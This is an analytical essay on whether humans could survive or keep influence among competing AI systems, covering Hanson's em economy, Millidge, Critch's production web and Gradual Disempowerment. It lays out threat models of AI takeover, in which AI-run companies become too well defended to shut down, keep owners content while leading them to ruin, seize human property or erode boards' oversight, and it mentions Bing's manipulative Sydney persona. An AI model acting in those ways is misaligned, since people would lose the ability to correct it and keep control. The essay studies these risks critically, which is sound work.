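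Another objection is that engineers already run very complicated systems with few failures. They use wide safety margins and backups so that small errors cancel out instead of building up, and a more intelligent engineer should be better at this. One reply to *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* used Boeing as a counterexample. After two crashes of its 737 Max led to closer scrutiny, a panel still blew out of another Max in flight because of small mistakes nobody had caught.

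The Boeing example shows that controls sometimes fail, which nobody had denied, but not that failures accumulate until they overwhelm the controls. Airlines could ground the aircraft and tighten the bolts. A better reply would be that ordinary engineering faults don't reproduce, whereas a fault that made a self-copying machine spread faster would become more common if nobody removed it.

Ellen also argues that intelligence makes the problem harder, because a more intelligent AI has more parts and far more ways for them to interact. 1,000 parts can form 499,500 pairs, and 2,000 parts can form just over four times as many. But engineers deal with this by keeping most parts separate. A well-designed AI could do the same, though it would be somewhat less flexible.

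If the argument is sound, an aligned AI should be able to realize this and shut itself down before it becomes dangerous. Petillo thinks whether it can depends on when it finds out. An AI still in a laboratory could tell its developers to stop. If an AI already ran much of the world, shutting down might give an advantage to whichever of its parts were hardest to switch off.

### Restraint and the time available

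An AI civilisation might also refrain from taking over the Earth because it had a strong norm against harming living things. In an exchange with Ellen, another forum user gave the example of India's sacred cows, which a more intelligent species has declined to eat for thousands of years. Ellen replied that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, and that cows need almost the same environment as people do, so people protect the cows' environment by protecting their own. Machines would have no such reason to protect ours. He added that virtually every machine would have to show restraint, because the few that didn't could keep growing until they killed us.

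A singleton might be able to make all its parts follow a norm against using certain land or energy. Competing AIs would find this harder to enforce, since each could gain by breaking the norm. They could still punish violators, but only if they noticed in time and were willing to accept the losses from punishing them.

The value of restraint depends partly on how quickly selection acts. *The convergent dynamic we missed* reports Landry's estimate that selection among machine parts would take less than 500 years to cause extinction. Machines would start with abilities copied from humans, exchange code almost instantly, and reproduce hardware in days to months. Ellen says elsewhere that calculating the actual rates is beyond his expertise. A sceptical commenter thought that a superintelligent AI might keep errors so rare that the effect would not be measurable before the sun exploded. Nobody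 has a model that could show which estimate is better.

Ellen also tries to support the short estimate with the growth of human energy use. He says that if this growth continues, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. A rough calculation that treats the Earth as a simple radiator suggests that energy use would have to grow about 100,000-fold, which takes 400 years at 2.9% a year but nearly 1,200 years at 1%. The machines would also have a reason to stop this growth earlier, since their computers run best in the cold. But a planet could become far too hot for humans while it was still cool enough for machines.

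### What a simple ecological model shows

Ecologists have a standard way to study whether one species will drive out another, the Lotka-Volterra competition model. Landry and Ellen do not use it, and the numbers here are invented, so the model is only an illustration. Let $H$ be the number of humans and $M$ the number of machines, in arbitrary units. The environment could support 100 units of humans if there were no machines, and 1,000 units of machines if there were no humans. Ecologists call these numbers carrying capacities. The two populations change as follows:

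$$\frac{dH}{dt}=r_H H\left(1-\frac{H+\alpha M}{100}\right),\qquad \frac{dM}{dt}=r_M M\left(1-\frac{M+\beta H}{1000}\right)$$

Here $r_H$ and $r_M$ are the rates at which the human and machine populations grow when they have plenty of room. Each unit of machines takes up as much of the humans' room as $\alpha$ units of humans would, and $\beta$ is the corresponding number for the effect of humans on machines.

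If humans hardly affect machines, so that $\beta$ is close to zero, the machines grow to about 1,000 units and the humans settle at about $100-1000\alpha$. The humans persist only if $\alpha$ is below 0.1, meaning that each unit of machines reduces their population by less than 0.1 of a unit. About half the human population remains if $\alpha$ is 0.05, and none remains if it is 0.12.

The growth rates don't appear in that result. Machines that reproduced faster would reach their limit sooner, but this would not change whether humans eventually survived. Extinction could take a long time. If $\alpha$ is 0.12, $r_H$ is 2% a year and the machines are already at their limit, the human population takes about 700 years to fall by 99%.

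The outcome depends heavily on how far the machines can expand. At an $\alpha$ of 0.05, humans do tolerably well alongside 1,000 units of machines. But if the machines learn to use deserts and oceans, and their carrying capacity rises to 2,000, humans die out, even though no individual machine has become more harmful. This result is the model's strongest support for Landry and Ellen, who expect machines to keep changing the environment in ways that make room for more machines.

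The model doesn't support Ellen's claim that restraint has to be almost universal. Suppose each careless machine does humans 0.5 of a unit of harm and careful ones do none. If one machine in ten is careless, the average harm is 0.05 and half the humans survive. Humans can survive only while fewer than one machine in five is careless. However, if the careless machines multiply just 1% a year faster than the careful ones, their share will rise from 10% to 20% in about 80 years. A norm of restraint could therefore last despite some cheating, but not if cheating helps machines multiply faster.

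The result also depends on which population was there first. If each unit of humans reduced the machine population by more than 10 units, machines could not establish themselves in a world already full of humans, even if they would have won had they arrived first. Humans currently have that kind of power, because they own the factories and can refuse to build more machines. They have the best chance of limiting the machine population while the machines still depend on them.

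The model is an example of *competitive exclusion*, the principle that two species which depend on the same limited resource can't coexist indefinitely in a stable environment. The biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated it in the 1930s by growing two species of single-celled *Paramecium* together until only one was left. Two species can coexist in the model only if each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's, which is most likely when they need different things.

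This is a problem for Landry and Ellen, who argue that machines would be deadly because their needs differ from ours. Machines that needed only frozen rock and sunlight in space would hardly compete with us. The real danger comes from competition for things both sides use, such as land and energy, and from pollution that harms people but not machines. That combination is quite possible, but it is a narrower claim than saying that silicon and carbon are incompatible.

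Competitive exclusion also fails to happen in some places where ecologists would expect it. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked why dozens of species of plankton live together in the same water when they compete for the same few nutrients. One explanation of this *paradox of the plankton* is that conditions keep changing, so they come to favor a losing species before it dies out. Others are that predators eat whichever species is most common, or that conditions differ between patches of water.

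Humans might benefit in the same way if disasters sometimes disabled machines but left people unharmed, as a solar storm or a fault shared by millions of copies of the same system might. But changing conditions help the weaker competitor only if some of those conditions favour it. Plankton that die out in one patch of water can also drift back in from another, whereas humans could return only if some had survived beyond the machines' reach.

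## Hanson's economy of competing emulated minds

Landry thought people would have nothing to offer self-sufficient machines in trade. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that people would still own capital, such as factories, buildings and shares, and could live very well on the income from it. He has made the best-developed case that humans could prosper among competing machine minds, although he expects most of those minds to be poor.

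In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considers what would happen if scientists learned to copy human brains before they learned to build human-level AI. They would work out how small parts of the brain, such as synapses, respond to their inputs. They would then scan one person's brain in enough detail to record the state of every part, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. This emulation, which Hanson at first called an upload and later an *em*, would behave like the original person. Nobody would need to understand how it thought, just as a programmer can move software to a new kind of computer without knowing how the software works.

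Hanson expected ems to arrive before human-level AI because AI progress seemed so slow. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about this future, he said that veteran AI researchers typically estimated that 20 years of progress had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. AI has since advanced much faster, and nobody has emulated a human brain. But most of Hanson's economics requires only a machine that can do a person's job and be copied cheaply, so it applies to AI too.

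### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's example is an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more lawyers like her. She will agree to be copied if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what it could earn. The copy doesn't need a childhood or a law degree. It can start life in debt for its own computer, as long as its wages will cover the repayments.

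Suppose, with invented figures, that an em working as a contract lawyer needs a computer costing £1,000 a year, that she wants another £1,000 to live on, and that contract lawyers earn £80,000. A lender can make a great deal of money by financing copies of her. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage, but copying remains profitable until the wage is close to £2,000. No human lawyer could live on that. Even if most ems find copying themselves repugnant, a few willing ones are enough to push the wage down this far, provided they can't agree among themselves to keep it up. Most contract lawyers would end up as copies of whichever capable em would work for the least.

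Competition would also tend to reduce her £1,000 of living expenses. Lenders would look for people who value life even when it is hard, because their copies would be the most likely to repay. Hanson expects the lineages with the best long-run return on investment to dominate eventually, so ems would take leisure only when it improved their work enough to cover its cost. An em might also regard the deletion of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. An AI with no wants of its own would cost only the £1,000 for the computer, so wages could fall further.

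### Why output grows so fast

Hanson announced the first version of his growth model in 1998, as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, begins with a standard equation for what an economy produces:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma},\qquad L=H+U$$

Output $Y$ depends on general technology $A$, labour $L$, ordinary computers $M$ and all other capital $K$. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Unusually, labour includes both human workers $H$ and machine workers $U$.

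While machine workers are too expensive to use, the economy grows at the rate

$$g=\frac{a+\alpha n+\gamma c}{1-\beta-\gamma}$$

where $a$ is the growth rate of technology, $n$ is that of the human population, and $c$ is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Once it pays to build machine workers, the rate becomes

$$g=\frac{a+(\alpha+\gamma)c}{1-\beta-(\alpha+\gamma)}$$

Hanson sets $\alpha$ at 0.25, $\beta$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, so $c$ is about 35%. The first formula then gives growth of 4.3% a year, which doubles output every 16 years. The second gives 45%, which doubles it every 18 months.

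Most of the difference comes from labour, whose weight of 0.25 now multiplies a growth rate of 35% instead of a population growth rate of 1.5%. The divisor also falls from 0.48 to 0.23, because the economy can now reinvest its output in workers as well as equipment. An article from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes this as closing the loop of growth. Today each extra machine adds a little less than the last unless there are more people to use it, and new workers take many years to raise.

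Hanson calls his estimate conservative, and in one respect it is, since faster growth does not speed up technology in the main model. But he also assumes that new capital is ready instantly and never wears out, which makes growth look faster than it would be. He cited an extrapolation of past growth in which the median date for a jump to a doubling time of one or two years was around 2025, and no such jump has happened. The promotional page for *The Age of Em* says the economy may double every few weeks, a much faster rate. In an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson puts the odds that the book's forecast is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. The economist Bryan Caplan complained in Econlib (2016) that the book's reasoning wasn't very rigorous even granting its premise.

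In the model, as in the story about the contract lawyer, once employers can buy machine workers, a human who does the same work can't earn more than the machine costs. If computer prices keep halving every two years, wages do too, and after 20 years they are about a thousandth of what they were.

The exception is work that customers want a human to do. If such work keeps a weight of 0.05 in the equation, output doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it. According to Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 17*, Tyler Cowen similarly expects people who work well with smart machines to become extremely rich and employ others as coaches, companions and the like. The Niskanen article points out that yoga tapes haven't replaced yoga instructors. Demand for human workers may keep wages up for a long time, but that depends on who has the money, since an AI that owned a fortune would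 have little use for a yoga instructor.

### Living on capital

Falling wages do not make humans poor if they own enough of the economy. If they keep a fixed share of the capital, their income grows as fast as output, which is 45% a year on Hanson's figures. "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer," he wrote in 1994. He advised readers to save more, spread their investments widely, and look for ways to trade a fraction of their future wages for other assets. He recommended the same strategy in case AI came before ems.

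The humans in this economy would be a very small, very rich minority. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan quotes Hanson as saying that the few humans who are not robots might keep a high standard of living, while most creatures descended from us would consume little more than they need to survive. Hanson doesn't regard this as a tragedy for the ems, because he thinks they would have chosen to have many poor copies of themselves over one rich one, much as parents give up luxuries to have children.

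The fixed share is an assumption, however, and nothing in the model guarantees it.

### Horses and Malthus

Bostrom accepts much of this economics but draws gloomier conclusions from it. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares human workers to horses. Carriages made horses more productive, so demand for horses rose. Cars then replaced horses, whose numbers in America collapsed. Machines have so far mostly helped human workers, as carriages helped horses, but they may not always do so. Hanson makes the same comparison in his growth paper and credits it to the AI researcher Nils Nilsson.

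Bostrom recognises that humans, unlike horses, own capital. Horses depended on owners who no longer needed them. People whose only asset is their ability to work are in the same position, unlike those with shares in the new economy. A paper discussed at the Hoover Institution takes the comparison further and argues that neither trade nor competition among superintelligent AIs is likely to protect humans. The history of horses offers some support. Many farmers and haulage firms competed with one another in the age of the tractor, and their competition only made them replace their horses sooner.

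Bostrom also expects a return to the conditions described by Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to grow until most people can barely feed themselves. Incomes have risen for the last few centuries because output grew faster than population, but ems could multiply as fast as factories could build computers to run them.

This makes a generous welfare state hard to sustain. If a government pays every mind £20,000 a year and running one costs £2,000, a mind that wants copies can keep itself alive and use the remaining £18,000 to run nine more, each of which then claims its own £20,000. If they all do the same, one claimant becomes a million in six years. Bostrom suggests making parents provide for their offspring from their own money instead of a common pool. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* noticed a similar difficulty with democracy. Most people think everyone should have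 a vote, nearly everyone should be free to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election. Those principles are hard to combine when anyone can buy more copies of themselves.

None of this directly harms a human who lives on dividends, but it matters a great deal if the ems' lives matter. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book, Bostrom warns against assuming that ems would be miserable just because we would be miserable in their place. Employers might well select workers who enjoyed constant work. It would be worse if consciousness were one of the handicaps discussed in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Ems could save money by handing more of their thinking to standard modules, until the most competitive systems consisted entirely of modules and were not conscious. Hanson's defence of the ems' poverty, that they would be glad to be alive, wouldn't apply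 to such systems.

### An illustration of a shrinking share

Even if everyone respects property, humans can lose their share of the economy by spending more than AIs do. The following figures are invented to show how this works. Humans begin with 90% of all capital and AI owners with 10%. All capital earns 50% a year, compounded continuously. Humans spend 10 percentage points of that and AI owners spend 2, so human wealth grows at 40% a year and AI wealth at 48%. After $t$ years the human share is

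$$\frac{90e^{0.40t}}{90e^{0.40t}+10e^{0.48t}}$$

After 28 years this comes to about 49%, so humans no longer own most of the economy. Yet their wealth has grown by a factor of $e^{11.2}$, or more than 70,000, and so has their spending. After 50 years their share is 14%. (Their wealth would by then have grown nearly 500-million-fold, which suggests that returns would have fallen long before.)

The people in this example are better off than anyone in history. But if influence follows ownership, they have lost influence, even though nobody stole from them. Many might not notice, since their bank balances would rise every year.

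Humans could also have avoided the loss quite cheaply by spending 2 points from the beginning, as the AI owners did. They would have kept their 90%. They would have spent only a fifth as much at first, but their wealth would have grown faster, and after about 20 years they would have been spending more than in the original example. But one person's saving makes almost no difference to humanity's share, so each person has a reason to spend and leave the saving to others.

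### Whether the machines would respect property

Hanson took seriously the possibility that ems would refuse to repay their loans and seize other people's capital. He compared this to short people getting together to kill all the tall people. Many groups could take over a society if they coordinated, but they rarely try. In his example, short people hold back because they know blond people might be targeted next and because some of their close friends are tall.

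Hanson wanted ems to live, work and do business with everyone else, and to use the same institutions, because violence is more common between groups that live apart. He thought it especially unwise to tax them heavily or treat them as property, and said a similar argument applied to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. His protection for human owners may therefore depend on giving the machines legal rights too. For ordinary defaults, he proposed that lenders refuse credit to every copy of an em if one of them had deliberately failed to repay.

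This is a good argument about groups whose members need each other, or can't be sure who the next victim will be. It is weaker for humans who do no work. AIs could take property from humans without casting much doubt on their contracts with one another, because the line between the two groups is clear. Hanson also compares ems to children, who could refuse to pay for their parents' pensions but don't. But children generally love their parents and expect to be old themselves, while no AI expects to become human.

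The speed of ems makes the problem worse. Hanson describes an em with a body 7 millimetres tall that thinks about 260 times faster than we do. If the economy ran at the speed of such ems, a human who bought a 30-year bond would be relying on them to honour a promise for 7,800 years of their own experience, and few human institutions have lasted nearly that long.

Humans could also lose their wealth without anyone breaking the law. Hanson suggested that governments tax ems and give the proceeds to people who had lost their wages, but he noted that, counting each copy separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. If copies could vote, they would probably vote to tax humans for the benefit of ems instead. Humans would look to them like an idle aristocracy, and in the illustration above, an annual tax of 40% on humans' capital would stop it growing. AIs without votes could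 still draft contracts that humans couldn't understand, or lobby for rules that favoured their own businesses. Humans could hire AIs to read the contracts, but this would work only if those AIs were loyal and as good as the ones on the other side.

### Millidge and the aristocrats

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks humans would probably lose their share even in peaceful conditions. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2024) compares humans to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, just when industry needed enormous investments. Within one or two centuries they had become unimportant.

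One reason was that factories and railways came to earn far more than land, which had always been the most valuable kind of capital. Aristocrats could in theory have bought a piece of everything, as an index fund does today, but much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily buy into. Many of those firms needed little outside money because their founders reinvested the profits from one mill or mine in the next.

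Human investors would face the same problem with companies that AIs founded. Millidge argues that to keep all the gains, humans would have to charge every AI business the most it could afford to pay for capital. Feudal landlords came close to doing this with their tenants, because a field's yield was fairly predictable. But nobody knows how much a new kind of business will earn, and its founders usually know more than its investors do. Some of the profit would therefore go to the founders, who could invest it for themselves.

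Millidge says that with any leakage at all, keeping control of a growing economy is essentially a mathematical impossibility. This is true in the very long run, but the rate of leakage matters enormously. If the economy doubles and humans keep 99% of the growth on their own capital, their share falls by only 0.5%, and after ten doublings they still have 95% of the share they started with. If they keep half, which Millidge thinks is more than incumbents usually manage, they have less than 6% of it left after ten doublings. At Hanson's pace that would take 15 years. (They would still be 58 times richer than before.)

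Leakage may be smaller than it was in the Industrial Revolution. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, writes in *Machine intelligence and capital* that machines, unlike people, can probably belong to whoever produces them. Shareholders could therefore own an AI's talent, which they could not do with an industrialist's. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* made a related point about alignment, arguing that the aristocrats would have done fine if they had owned 90% of the capital and 90% of the industrialists and workers had been wholly devoted to enriching them. So leakage is mainly a danger if AIs own themselves or serve their owners badly.

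Owning a company is also different from running it. Managers know more than shareholders and care more about the details, and Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AIs that think faster than any human investor. People might lose control of the economy while still owning nearly all of it.

Other commenters disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another replied that this average leaves out families who lost everything to revolution or land reform. Both seem to be right. The heirs who kept their property did well, but even they no longer run the country. Millidge says that a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did. He expects humans to be much better off during the transition, which he thinks would last decades or centuries, while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.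 He says humanity can keep control only if it prevents populations of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently, and Hanson's economy consists almost entirely of such populations.

### Land, energy and people who own nothing

Millidge is less sure that humans would survive. He thinks it depends on how fiercely AIs compete and whether they need the same resources as humans, because they might price humans out of things like energy.

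The illustration shows how this could happen even as people get richer. Over the 28 years, human wealth grows about 73,000-fold, but total wealth grows about 134,000-fold. If the supply of land is fixed and its price rises in line with total wealth, everything humans own will buy only about 54% as much land as it did at the start, although they can afford far more manufactured goods. Food and electricity both require land. For goods like these, welfare depends on the human share of wealth after all, and if that share keeps shrinking, survival could come to depend on it too. Humans who owned farmland and refused to sell it would be safer than those who rented, though a land tax could remove that protection.

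Averages also hide the people who start with no capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell discusses Thomas Piketty's argument that the fortunes of the rich grow faster than those of the poor, partly because the rich save more but mainly because they earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, for example, America's larger university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. These differences matter less while most income comes from work. After full automation, nearly all income would come from capital, so a few families might own most of the human share.

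Charity could support everyone else if the rich became rich enough. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that the givers it considers would need to be about 70,000 times richer before they could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. In its illustration, that growth takes 28 years, and people without wages would need support in the meantime. The essay also warns that powerful people would have less incentive to care about everyone else. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a description of the best case as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". Everyone there lives well on the proceeds of AI, as Norwegians do on oil, but people without a lot of capital have no chance of affecting the wider world.

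It would be safer to give people capital before they need it. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal for the government to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares when they turn 18, and stop them from selling it straight away. Hanson's idea of exchanging part of one's future wages for shares would cost the government nothing, but people would have to do it early, since nobody will pay for a portion of wages they expect to disappear.

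## The production web and gradual disempowerment

Hanson expected humans to live well as shareholders once machines had taken their jobs. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks companies could also stop serving their shareholders, even if no AI rebels and no single company is to blame. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) contains several versions of a story in which this leads to human extinction.

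### The production web

The story begins with software that helps managers by analysing their company's cash flow and communications and recommending more profitable decisions. The software turns out to be good enough to manage staff directly, even when they quarrel. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at every level, including some chief executives.

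The most automated companies can negotiate deals faster than the rest, so they increasingly trade with one another. They include construction firms, utilities, materials suppliers, and factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they need nothing from other companies, and Critch calls their network the *production web*. One member develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

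At this stage most people are doing well, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But the companies find human banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even the boards of directors can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. The companies are hard to take to court, because competition cases depend on whether a company has harmed consumers, and consumers are getting more for less.

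The companies' software learned its goals from what made businesses productive, and those goals turn out to conflict with human survival. By the time people are sure of this, they rely on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies now have no reason to please anyone, so they do less and less for people. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until no human can survive.

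People lose influence early in this story, while their welfare is still rising, and that is largely why they don't act in time.

### A process that doesn't depend on who carries it out

Critch then changes the details, but every version ends in extinction. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up with the companies, while governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. But some countries offer looser rules, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose importance. The fastest version takes little more than a year to get out of control. It starts with automated trading organisations that build free houses and give away food, and some religious leaders call them a miracle.

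Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who leads. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else. Similarly, correcting or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little, because a competitor would take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the pressure to compete, as well as give individual AIs better goals.

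Almost nobody wants the outcome that the production web leads to. The process continues only while people fail to agree to stop it and companies keep taking the most efficient step available. One reviewer of the essay objected that big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist automation. This could delay the process considerably, but would stop it only if the resistance lasted.

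### Christiano's objection

In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano asked why the shareholders end up with nothing. He argued that an AI faithful to its company's owners would automate, trade and reinvest as fast as any rival, but would eventually use the proceeds for the owners' benefit. If oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as electricity. Long before that, a faithful AI chief executive would explain the danger to the board and ask for help in avoiding it. Christiano concluded that the AIs in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, so the best remedy is to learn how to make each AI faithful.

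Critch replied that the boards would give up their chance to hear the warning. In his scenario, the AI at first meets with its board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them, even after it warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but they can't reach an agreement, and antitrust law may be an obstacle. An AI can serve its board faithfully and still be bad at bargaining with other companies.

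Critch also thinks of faithfulness as a matter of degree. If you multiply 1 by itself a million times you still have 1, but if you do the same with 0.9999 you have practically nothing. (This comparison assumes that small errors compound and nobody corrects them, which is the point in dispute.)

Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owners happy day to day while leading them to an outcome they would hate is a textbook case of misalignment. He seems to be right, which means he and Critch disagree less than it first appears. Both accept that companies might deploy AIs that aren't faithful enough. Christiano would mainly try to make faithful AI easier to build, while Critch would mainly try to help competitors reach agreements.

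Another commenter extended Christiano's point to governments. A handful of states control much of the world's economy, have legal power over the companies, and have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If honest AI advisers told the leaders of these states that the present course would kill them and everyone else, the leaders would have every reason to stop it and would be few enough to negotiate. The commenter conceded that this might change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could prevent it.

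These replies work better against the claim that humans would go extinct than against the claim that they would lose influence. Leaders may act on a warning that they are about to die, but they are less likely to act on a warning that delegating one more decision will leave people slightly less in charge, especially if delegating it makes money.

Critch was not reassured, and in the same discussion he saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humans died out this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. By 2024 he thought there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to its extinction.

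### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, quote that last estimate and make a more general argument about why the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. Another, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more, is that the systems have needed people to do the work. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

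Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. You can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and you can pay for it because somebody pays you for your work. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, money will by default stop going to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what people want.

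Kulveit and colleagues, like Bostrom, think AI may replace workers, whereas earlier machines mostly helped them. Employers who use AI also avoid many of the costs that the law attaches to human workers, such as minimum wages and social security contributions. When people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, which increases the need to switch to AI. In the paper's illustrative model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

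Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AIs outbid them for land and energy, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. People might lack food yet have unlimited entertainment, because thinking would be cheap in such an economy.

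*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the harm ideas and customs can do has been limited because they have always needed people to pass them on. An ideology that destroys its followers also destroys its means of spreading. If AI systems create, share and consume culture themselves, an ideology could survive without human followers and do far more damage.

Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out a similar character in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues interpret Sydney as a cultural pattern that spread because machines could easily reproduce it. However, it also spread because people found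 it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture can function without people.

They expect the milder form of disempowerment to resemble the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in these cultures have better tools and wider audiences than before, but the cultures have little influence over the countries around them. Human art and literature could likewise flourish while most culture passed between machines.

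The *state* has needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments extended education and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. AI could supply tax revenue, policing and administration. It could also predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

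Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Such states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they face less pressure to listen to anyone else. Norway is a partial counterexample because it has earned a lot from oil and remained a democracy. Good institutions may outlast some of the conditions that produced them, but Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its government and army.

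### How one loss speeds the others

If the economy stops paying people, the state could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift power from citizens to the state, because a government that once depended on them for revenue would become the source of their income. Protecting people from manipulative AI culture would likewise give the state more control over what they read. Giving voters more direct power would help limit that control, but it would also leave the state more exposed to AI's influence on their opinions.

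Influence in one area can also lead to influence in another. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could use their profits to lobby for looser rules, which would let them replace more workers and increase their profits again. This could happen without anyone planning the final result, even if each AI does what its owner asked.

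In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales makes a related argument about a multipolar world in which humans and their institutions still hold power. He assumes that no AI seeks unlimited resources and that change is slow enough for people to follow. Even so, he thinks harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment could interact to do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For instance, people who have lost their jobs may be easier to mislead, and a misled electorate may be slower to help them. Bales deliberately leaves out ways AI might reduce these harms, and he claims only that the danger is plausible enough to study.

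Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible. But connections between societal systems can also slow this loss. Workers who are losing their jobs could vote to tax AI companies or to secure a share in them while they still have bargaining power. Showing that the harmful connections will outweigh the helpful ones would require some idea of how fast each operates, which the paper doesn't estimate.

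### Two states run by AI

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, imagines two countries run by AI in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to satisfying its people's every desire, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. The second becomes more powerful, perhaps conquers the first, and may eventually get rid of its own people as well.

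How well this argument works depends on how much people cost, and on whether the cost rises as the economy grows. Suppose the two countries start out equal in size and earn the same return on whatever they invest. The growth-minded country spends nothing on people, while the caring country always spends a fraction $c$ of its output on them and invests the rest. By the time the growth-minded country has doubled in size $n$ times, the caring country's size relative to it is

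$$2^{-cn}$$

The caring country therefore falls to half its rival's size after $1/c$ doublings. If it spends 50% of its output on people, this takes two doublings, or three years at the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's growth model. At 10% it takes 15 years, and at 1% it takes 150.

In his exchange with Critch, Christiano similarly estimated that someone who saved 95% of their income while the average was 99% would lose about half their share of the world by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. On the assumptions used here, they would lose just under a third. He concluded that preserving human values takes too few resources for competition to matter much.

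People may also be content with a fixed standard of living, in which case their cost becomes trivial as the economy grows. Suppose the caring country spends 70% of its *initial* output on people, roughly the share that American consumers spend today, and never raises the amount. Its relative size is then

$$0.3+0.7\cdot 2^{-n}$$

The caring country falls towards 30% of its rival's size and then stays there. If both economies had already grown tenfold before the contest began, the same spending would take only 7% of output, and the caring country would settle at 93% of its rival's size. Generosity is therefore most costly early on, while human consumption is still a large part of the economy. This fits what Critch told Christiano. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans was tiny, but he worried about the period when AI was first taking over the economy.

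Keeping people in charge may cost much more than feeding them. If an AI can agree on a contract in a minute and a human director needs a day to approve it, a company that waits for the director takes more than a thousand times as long. Getting richer doesn't solve this, because it doesn't make the director read faster. If human approval halves a country's growth rate, it has the same effect as spending half the country's output on people forever. Competition is therefore a greater threat to human influence than to human welfare.

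According to Scientific American's article, people should stay economically relevant. That is good advice while people are still useful, but if AI does every job better, a country that reserves jobs for people is just paying to support them in another way.

### A lead, a treaty or a strong defence

A caring country could afford to be generous if it started ahead. In the example with fixed spending, a country that began four times as large as its rival would still be 20% larger in the long run. If its spending always took 10% of output, the same lead would last for 20 doublings, or 30 years at Hanson's pace. A lead solves the problem if people accept a fixed standard of living, and otherwise only postpones it. The leading country might also use the time to stop rivals from catching up, which would bring the world closer to a singleton.

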